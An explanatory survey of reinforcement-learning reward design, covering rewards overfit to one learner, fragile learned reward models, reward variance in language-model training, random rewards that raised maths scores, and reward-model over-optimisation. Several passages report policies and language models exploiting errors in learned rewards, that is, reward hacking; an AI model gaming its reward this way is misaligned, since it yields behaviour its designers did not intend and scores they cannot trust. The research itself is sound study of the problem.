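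The fish-and-worms example gives some direct evidence about keeping an old reward, though when the learner gets a longer training budget rather than a better planner. Sorg compared how agents did during training with the best reward for 25,000 steps and the best reward for 26,000. The first agent soon settled on eating worms, which earned a steady 0.04 per step. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but then earned more per step and had overtaken the first by step 26,000. With more time, the first agent would mostly have kept eating worms.

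Later researchers have transferred learned rewards to different agents. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce rewards from the agent's whole history. They adjusted the network over many lifetimes, each starting with a random policy, to maximise the agent's reward from the actual task. In one small grid world, the agent has to find out which of three objects is worth collecting. The network learned to reward the agent for trying the two objects that might be valuable and then returning to the better one.

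Zheng and colleagues trained this reward with actor-critic agents, which use a policy-gradient method together with estimates of future reward. It also helped agents whose movement controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning. They think it worked with new actions because the network rewards changes in the agent's situation, whatever action caused them. The new agents still faced the same task, though, and the task gave a more capable agent no obvious way to exploit the reward.

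Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an evolutionary search to tune a reward on two tasks with keys and doors, then tested it both on a third task and with a new action. The reward gave PPO agents a bonus for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. Each event relieved a simulated "need", and the bonus depended on how much need it relieved. On the third task, the average success rate over training was 0.457, compared with 0.004 for PPO with the task reward alone. Still, only four of the 20 runs solved that task reliably by the end. All 20 runs solved it with a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door.

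Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that relieved all the needs at once. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that PPO achieved on that task with no bonus. Both conditions used the same learning algorithm, so this tested a change in the available actions, not a stronger learner.

The failure looks more like a weak signal than exploitation of the bonus. The bonus is at most about 0.64 per episode, and an agent can collect nearly all of it by using the new action at the start. An optimal agent would do that once and then solve the task for the task reward. But late in training, the agents were still acting fairly randomly and used the new action on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from purely random choice. Because they could now get the bonus without touching a key or a door, it no longer guided them towards solving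 the task.

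## Rewards that work with one algorithm and fail with another

Designers have good reason to adjust a reward for a learner with short foresight or a faulty model. But a reward can also suit one standard algorithm and not another when both can learn the task. Designers may not notice this, because they usually find a reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does, then editing the reward and training again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Their co-author Knox explains in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that the designer picks an algorithm for these tests. The finished reward may therefore be tuned to that algorithm.

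### What counts as an overfit reward

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones. They treat the reward as the model and learning contexts (combinations of a learner and an environment) as the examples.

Write S(r, D) for the average score on the designer's objective when reward r trains agents across a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a small set of contexts D₁, relative to a wider set D, if some other reward r₂ satisfies both of these inequalities:

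S(r₁, D₁) > S(r₂, D₁)

S(r₁, D) < S(r₂, D)

Suppose r₁ scores 100 with PPO and 20 with Q-learning, while r₂ scores 80 with both. If the two algorithms have equal weight in the wider set of learners, r₁ averages 60 and r₂ averages 80, so r₁ is overfit to PPO. If PPO has 80% of the weight, r₁ averages 84 and is the better reward. The choice therefore depends on which learners the designer expects to use. Someone who will use only PPO should choose r₁, which is also the better of the two under the optimal reward problem.

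### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

The test environment is a modified version of a gridworld from the 2009 paper on the optimal reward problem. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating ends its hunger for one step. The designer's metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

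A reward in this world is a list of four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The designer's metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded rewards that obviously favour drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, at different discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates.)

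Neural-network methods take longer to train, so the comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by practitioners, with 5,000 episodes per agent. The algorithms were ordinary Q-learning, PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic, another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (double deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network).

The researchers scored each reward by the number of steps without hunger over all of training. They ranked the rewards for each learner and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

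| Rewards | Learners compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
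| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two learners rank a random pair of rewards in the same order about 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. PPO and A2C agreed most often, about 63% of the time.

A single reward could also do very well with one learner and very badly with another. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is positive only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. In 1,000 further Q-learning runs with this reward, the agent averaged about 94,300 steps without hunger (47 per episode) at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 (6 per episode) at 0.99.

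This reward ranks policies just as the designer's metric does. Under the rules of the game, the agent has a 90% chance of not being thirsty on the step after a bite, whatever its policy. Each step without hunger therefore adds 0.99 to the return on average (0.9 × 1.1), on top of a constant −1 per step. Any reward whose first two numbers are equal gives the same ranking, provided it is higher on average when the agent is not hungry.

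The poor result at 0.99 must therefore come from learning. One possible reason is the constant −1, which adds up to −100 over a long future at a discount factor of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near zero, it may need far more updates at 0.99 before a difference of about 1 stands out.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] worked well with DDQN, whose agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. With A2C, the average was 107, or about one every 47 episodes. The A2C agents may have stayed beside the water, where constant drinking earns about 0.17 per step, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

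### What practitioners did

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Their agents' scores on the designer's metric determined who got a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the metric itself, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and they tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

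To check for overfitting, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if an earlier reward produced over 20,000 more steps without hunger with at least one of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout had overfit. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

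This test is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't account for the algorithm each participant used, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward was better with that algorithm. Some participants may simply have picked a worse reward. Participants who tried more rewards also had more chances to fail the test.

The study found a separate fault in 16 of the 30 submitted rewards (53%), which failed to encode the task in some layouts. In those layouts, the best policy under the reward scored worse on the designer's metric than the best policy under the metric itself. One participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy under it was to stay hungry beside the water, because the long walk to the food wasn't worth it.

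Most participants (83%) set their rewards by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being hungry was better than being thirsty and chose the rewards [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], which make endless drinking the best policy.

A designer may be able to make an overfit reward work by changing the learner. For example, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] has the right goal and works at a discount factor of 0.8. If a reward encodes the wrong task, so that its best policy is to drink forever, a better learner won't help because it is more likely to find that policy.

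### How far to trust the low correlations

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain. The domain is also small, which could make the study understate or overstate overfitting. A designer who sets only four numbers has few ways to tailor a reward to a learner, so richer rewards might produce more overfitting. But many of the 5,196 rewards must be nearly equivalent, and their order may be mostly luck.

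Ten agents per reward may be too few to rank rewards that perform so similarly, particularly as the positions of the food and water also vary. Ranking the rewards twice with the same learner and new random seeds would help show how much the rankings vary by chance. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3, a correlation of 0.1 between different learners would be much weaker evidence that the learner affects the ranking. The main results don't include this comparison.

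The choice of the 107 rewards probably lowered the correlations too. All of them encode the task in the easy layouts, so the set leaves out many bad rewards that would rank near the bottom with every algorithm. Some may encode the wrong task in the hard layouts, where an algorithm that optimises the reward well could score worse than one that doesn't.

The most striking gap also shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment. They had chosen [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] because its results with DDQN and A2C were so far apart, and choosing this way tends to pick out lucky and unlucky runs. In 30 new runs per algorithm, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but it had fallen from a factor of two thousand to a factor of nine. At least some of the new A2C agents must have learned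 to eat.

The score mixes learning speed with the quality of the final policy. An agent that stayed hungry for the first 87% of training and then did as well as the average agent at a discount factor of 0.8 would total about 12,600, the same as the average at 0.99. A designer who uses only the finished policy might be happy with that agent. This reasoning does not apply to the original A2C total of 107, because those agents hardly ate at any point in training.

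The designer's own metric also did well as a reward, ranking best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C. For Q-learning, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] at a discount factor of 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] at 0.5. Both have equal first and second numbers, so both rank policies as the metric does. The winning rewards differed in how easy they were to learn from. This lends some support to Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the outcome, at least in a task where agents reach the outcome often enough to learn from it.

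### Evidence from other tasks

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the ranking experiment on a larger task, but several studies are relevant. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft. They paired 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of a setting such as the discount factor or learning rate, and ran each pair ten times. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the settings, and the best weight on speed depended on them less. The best weight on tilting hardly changed and was usually near zero. Some weights gave poor results at every setting tried, so not every failure is specific to a learner.

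Dierkes and colleagues also tuned rewards and settings automatically on four tasks. With SAC, a simulated humanoid's median score for distance walked was 3,273 before tuning, 4,881 after tuning only the settings, 5,284 after tuning only the reward and 6,033 after tuning both. For a simulated four-legged robot, tuning only the settings worked about as well as tuning both. The humanoid's gains could come from two unrelated improvements adding up, so they don't prove that the best reward depends on the settings. The spacecraft experiment is more direct evidence of that dependence.

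*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) compares algorithms that learn to choose the next type of change for a program that gradually improves a solution, such as a set of delivery routes. On a delivery problem, DDQN did about as well as most other methods with a reward for rapid improvement, but worst of all with a reward on a logarithmic scale. PPO's results depended less on the reward. The paper's explanation is that DDQN chooses actions directly from its estimates of future reward, whereas PPO uses such estimates only to guide training.

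Sometimes an algorithm does badly whatever the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, PPO reached poor policies with the original reward and learned slowly with a rescaled one, while DDQN did well without discounting. A designer who saw only the PPO results might have kept editing the reward when the algorithm or its settings were the problem.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, returned to Hungry Thirsty in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). They asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards. To avoid favouring one learner, the researchers judged each reward by its average results across 54 learners, covering every combination of three algorithms, six learning rates and three exploration rates.

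Practitioners who saw only the rewards chose the better one 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw how well each reward's ranking of 12 sample runs agreed with an expert's ranking, a measure that requires no training on the candidate rewards. So some rewards are better than others across a range of learners, and people can tell which in advance. However, the three algorithms are closely related, and a reward that is better on average may still be worse for an individual learner. The study also used only a few hand-picked pairs of rewards.

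In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people tuning a reward for a lander received similar feedback. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on rewards tuned without the feedback.

### Reusing a learned reward on a fresh policy

Even with the same algorithm and settings, a new agent can fail on a reward that seemed to work for an earlier one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. An agent called the sampler produces the clips and trains on the reward model while the model is still learning. Researchers usually judge the method by how well the sampler does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it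 to train a new, randomly initialised agent, the relearner.

In one experiment, the agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied the sampler's total training between one and eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the samplers ran better but the relearners ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler soon produces mostly good runs, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the stages between bad running and good. The reward model can then help an agent that already runs well but is a poor guide for one just starting to learn. The sampler avoided this problem because it had trained on earlier versions of the reward model. If this explanation is right, the adequacy of the final reward depended on the policy the agent started with.

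In a gridworld experiment, some policies exploited the learned reward instead. The agent was supposed to stay in one of two rooms. The sampler seldom entered the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. The researchers froze each reward model and computed a near-optimal policy for it. Some of these policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. Averaging five reward models made the mistaken rewards smaller, and every new policy then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores hardly changed with averaging, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the improvement.

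These were simple tasks with simulated human judgements. In another small gridworld, extra sampler training did not clearly harm the relearners. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a similar retraining test. The method keeps a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. New PPO policies trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control.

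Training for much longer than during the repair improved the pandemic policies further but made the glucose policies worse, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair.

### Comparing algorithms on a shared reward

Researchers often compare algorithms by training them all on one reward. Even though every algorithm gets the same task, the comparison favors one of them if someone used it to tune the reward. For example, comparing DDQN and A2C on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] would make A2C look almost useless, although that reward is far from the best one for A2C. The problem is worse if the researchers also use the tuned reward to measure success.

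In an ablation study, researchers remove part of an algorithm to see whether that part helps. Booth and colleagues warn that if the researchers tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may drop just because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. They recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learner. Researchers could then tune the training reward separately for each algorithm and score every policy on the same fixed objective. Knox and colleagues similarly advise against editing the main reward to improve an agent's performance, and would confine such tuning to a separate shaping reward.

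Tuning the reward separately for each algorithm takes more computation, though perhaps not much more for researchers who already tune each algorithm's settings. In the SAC experiments by Dierkes and colleagues, tuning the reward and settings together usually needed about a third of the search budget to match the better result from tuning either one alone. For a fair comparison, each algorithm would need the same budget for tuning its reward.

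The same difficulty arises when researchers compare reward design methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains the same learner on every candidate reward for a given benchmark. For two of its four benchmarks, this learner is PPO with default settings, which the paper calls "deliberately modest". A stronger learner would solve several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward, and the differences between design methods would disappear. The resulting rankings therefore apply to a modest learner and might matter little to a team using a stronger one on easy tasks.

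## Reward models that teach one language model and not another

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually choose a reward model using a benchmark that ranks reward models by how often they prefer the better of two answers. The ranking doesn't take into account which language model will be trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a ranking can mislead, because how fast a language model learns also depends on which answers it already tends to give. They cite three earlier papers in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better language models. In one of these, Yanjun Chen and colleagues (2024) called this the "accuracy paradox".

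### Accuracy and reward variance

For a given prompt, let g(y) be the score of answer y on the designer's objective and r(y) its score from the reward model. Accuracy compares the two rankings:

accuracy of r = share of answer pairs (y, y′) for which r(y) − r(y′) has the same sign as g(y) − g(y′)

Reward variance depends on the language model π as well:

Var(r, π) = average of (r(y) − r̄)² over answers y sampled from π

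Here r̄ is the average of r(y) over the same answers. The variance is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it is high when the reward model gives widely different scores to answers that π is likely to give.

Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. If a reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, its rewards have a variance of 0.16. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is only 0.0001. Both reward models are perfectly accurate. The variance also depends on the language model. For one that gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time, the variance of the first reward model's scores falls to about 0.0006.

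### Three theorems about training time

The first theorem sets a minimum training time. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the time until the average score on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then:

t ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

The constant C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the score on any reward, including the designer's objective. With C fixed, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10.

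Policy-gradient updates depend on how far each answer's score is from the average, so they are tiny when all the likely answers score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that this low variance also prevents the updates from growing quickly once training is under way.

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the designer's score. This happens when the reward model ranks answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to produce. Training the same policy with an almost wholly inaccurate reward model can raise the designer's score quickly, if that reward model gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. It can rank all the other answers backwards, so that with 1,000 possible answers its accuracy is at most 0.2%.

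"Quickly" here means in time at most roughly 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good answer. If the language model almost never gives that answer, training may be slow even with this reward model.

The third theorem shows that which of two reward models is the better teacher can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and a bad answer, C. One reward model gives 1 to A and 0 to the others, and another gives 1 to B and 0 to the others. Two language models both start with about a 20% chance of giving a good answer. The first gives A about 20% of the time and B once in a million attempts, while the second does the opposite.

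The table shows the reward variance and how long training without a KL penalty takes to raise the share of good answers to 50%. Training time is the number of updates multiplied by their size.

| Starting policy | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B one in a million | Variance 0.16, time about 3 | Variance 0.000001, time about 600,000 |
| A one in a million, B 20% | Variance 0.000001, time about 600,000 | Variance 0.16, time about 3 |

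Both rewards are faithful, since always giving A and always giving B are equally good by the designer's objective. They also have the same accuracy, one pair in three. In the slow cases, therefore, the reward signal is weak, and no one could have predicted from faithfulness or accuracy which language model would have trouble.

The proofs simplify real training in two ways. The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number. In a real network, making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, which could help or hurt learning. All three theorems also assume exact gradients and very small updates, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a sample of answers.

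### Experiments with reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the designer's objective.

The experiment used five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences, which differed in how many of their training comparisons used Pythia's own answers instead of answers from an existing dataset. A sixth was perfectly accurate because it kept ArmoRM's ranking, but it had low variance because its scores were squeezed together. All the rewards were put on a common scale before they were compared.

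| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the designer's score significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one epoch (a pass through the training prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain on the designer's objective. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain on the designer's objective. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, at 0.94.

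These correlations come from about half a dozen reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy might not correlate negatively with progress in other sets of reward models. The experiment is stronger evidence that accuracy can be a poor guide to progress than that it usually is.

ArmoRM's scores also had a lower variance than those of any of the five trained reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those imperfect copies could raise the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from the copies levelled off sooner, and the ArmoRM score could fall as the language model exploited the copies' errors. A designer who can train only briefly might therefore do better with an imperfect copy of the objective, much as Sorg's short-lived agents did better with a reward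 for worms.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would not easily fix the problem. When the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimated updates, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the pattern.

Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models on four public reward models, which scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. The reward model that produced the highest score on the objective differed between language models and was not always the most accurate. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in training reward, but those gains didn't carry over to the objective because the reward model was too inaccurate.

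Low variance is not a problem in best-of-n sampling, because only the order of the scores matters. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n answers by the designer's objective, even if the scores differ by a millionth. The squeezed reward that trained Pythia so slowly would therefore be ideal for selecting among Pythia's answers.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

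A reward can be perfectly accurate and still fail to teach a model, and training can appear to succeed even when the reward carries no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained language models on maths problems with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for a correct answer with progressively worse substitutes. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before this training.

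| What earned the reward | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin flip had no connection with the answer, but the wrong answers were ones the starting model had favoured. Some may have been close to correct, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

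Most of these substitute rewards barely improved models from other families, and some made them worse. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially when rewarded for correct answers but hardly changed when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

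Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% with no training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

An existing habit can also make a model perform worse. A previously fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better when it didn't. Rewarding correct formatting made this model worse, while rewarding it only in answers without Python raised the model's score by 8.9 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same restriction eliminated the gain from the formatting reward.

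### Competing explanations

Coin flips push right and wrong answers up or down equally often, so it is not obvious why training on them would have a consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the policy. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further but keeps those that would bring it back.

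Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show how clipping can favour a model's existing habits by making likely tokens likelier. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because its probability would then be 1.02. It can fall by 20%, and clipping then favours the updates that raise it again. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross the 20% limit in either direction, so the corrections roughly cancel.

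When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, coin flips no longer gave a reliable gain, though individual runs varied widely.

Wu and colleagues think the most important habit is recalling the test itself. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both scored zero on problems from a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, Qwen improved steadily only with a reward for accurate answers, and random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. An analysis of Qwen's internal layers in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports a memory-based explanation.

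A low starting score may also have exaggerated the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained models did much better without the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that low starting scores inflated the reported gains.

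Other results are hard to explain by memorisation alone. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. They calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They suggest instead that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

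Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether answer quality could explain the difference between learners. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

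| Source of the stored answers | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the difference must come from the learner's state. The test problems were synthetic arithmetic, so memorised test answers are an unlikely cause. The mean gains were modest, but individual runs varied widely, with one taking the later version from 13.5% to 80%.

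The starting policy also matters when the reward is correct. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5% before training. After training with the same reward for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations could also be right about different cases. Clipping might strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which could be recalling an answer in one model and writing useful code in another.

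### When a reward with no information passes

A coin-flip reward averages 0.5 whatever the model does, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that gets every problem wrong. This makes it about as unfaithful as a reward can be. But if the designer requires 65% accuracy on MATH-500, the coin flip is adequate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this algorithm and budget, because training on it raised the model's accuracy to about 71%.

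The first theorem by Razin and colleagues describes idealised training, in which a policy scored by coin flips would never move. Averaged over the flips, every answer has the same score, so the reward variance and the exact gradient are both zero. Real training moves the policy because each update uses a limited sample of answers and random scores, and clipping can give that movement a direction. The improvement therefore comes from the algorithm and from what the model learned in pretraining.

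To find out how much a reward contributed to a good result, a researcher can train the same learner with rewards decided by a coin flip and compare the results. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as a standard control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded, 7.7 points more than with random rewards. For OLMo-2-7B at the end of its main pretraining, Mao and colleagues measured average gains on their arithmetic problems of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones, a difference of about 75 points.

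The pass may also reflect a poor test. If the designer wants a model that can solve new problems, a score on problems the model has memorised doesn't measure that ability. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The correct-answer reward had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

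Even on fresh problems, an average can hide large differences between training runs. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, eight runs with random rewards raised the later OLMo version's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5% to about 40%. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged close to their starting accuracy. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

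A developer who wants to reuse a reward needs to compare it with a coin-flip reward, because the next model may not have the same useful behaviors as the first. A developer who only wants a good finished model may not care what the reward contributed.

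## More optimisation against the same reward

A developer who has settled on a language model and a reward model still has to decide how hard to optimise. They can optimise harder by training for longer, weakening the KL penalty, or choosing from more answers in best-of-n sampling. In the Pythia experiments by Razin and colleagues, long training on an imperfect copy of a reward could lower the score on the original, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

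### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation with a reward model in place of human judges, as Razin and colleagues later did. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the designer's objective. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

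The gold score first rose and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and the gold score starts to fall sooner when β is larger. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

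Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Position where the gain is back to zero | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

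For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, suppose we rank all the starting model's answers by reward, and let u be the share of them that a given answer beats. Then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one random answer, and has density nu^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(nu^(n−1)) over best-of-n answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives the formula. If answers can tie or repeat, the formula is an upper bound.

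Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, n is about 147 and the gain is 1. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, where the KL divergence is 16 and n is about 24 million samples per prompt. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence, so few developers would sample enough answers to lose the whole gain.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

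Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (PPO) used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. A KL divergence of 10 might be past the peak for best-of-n and well short of it for PPO. One reason KL divergence isn't comparable between methods is that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without affecting either score. At the same training reward, the two methods' results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

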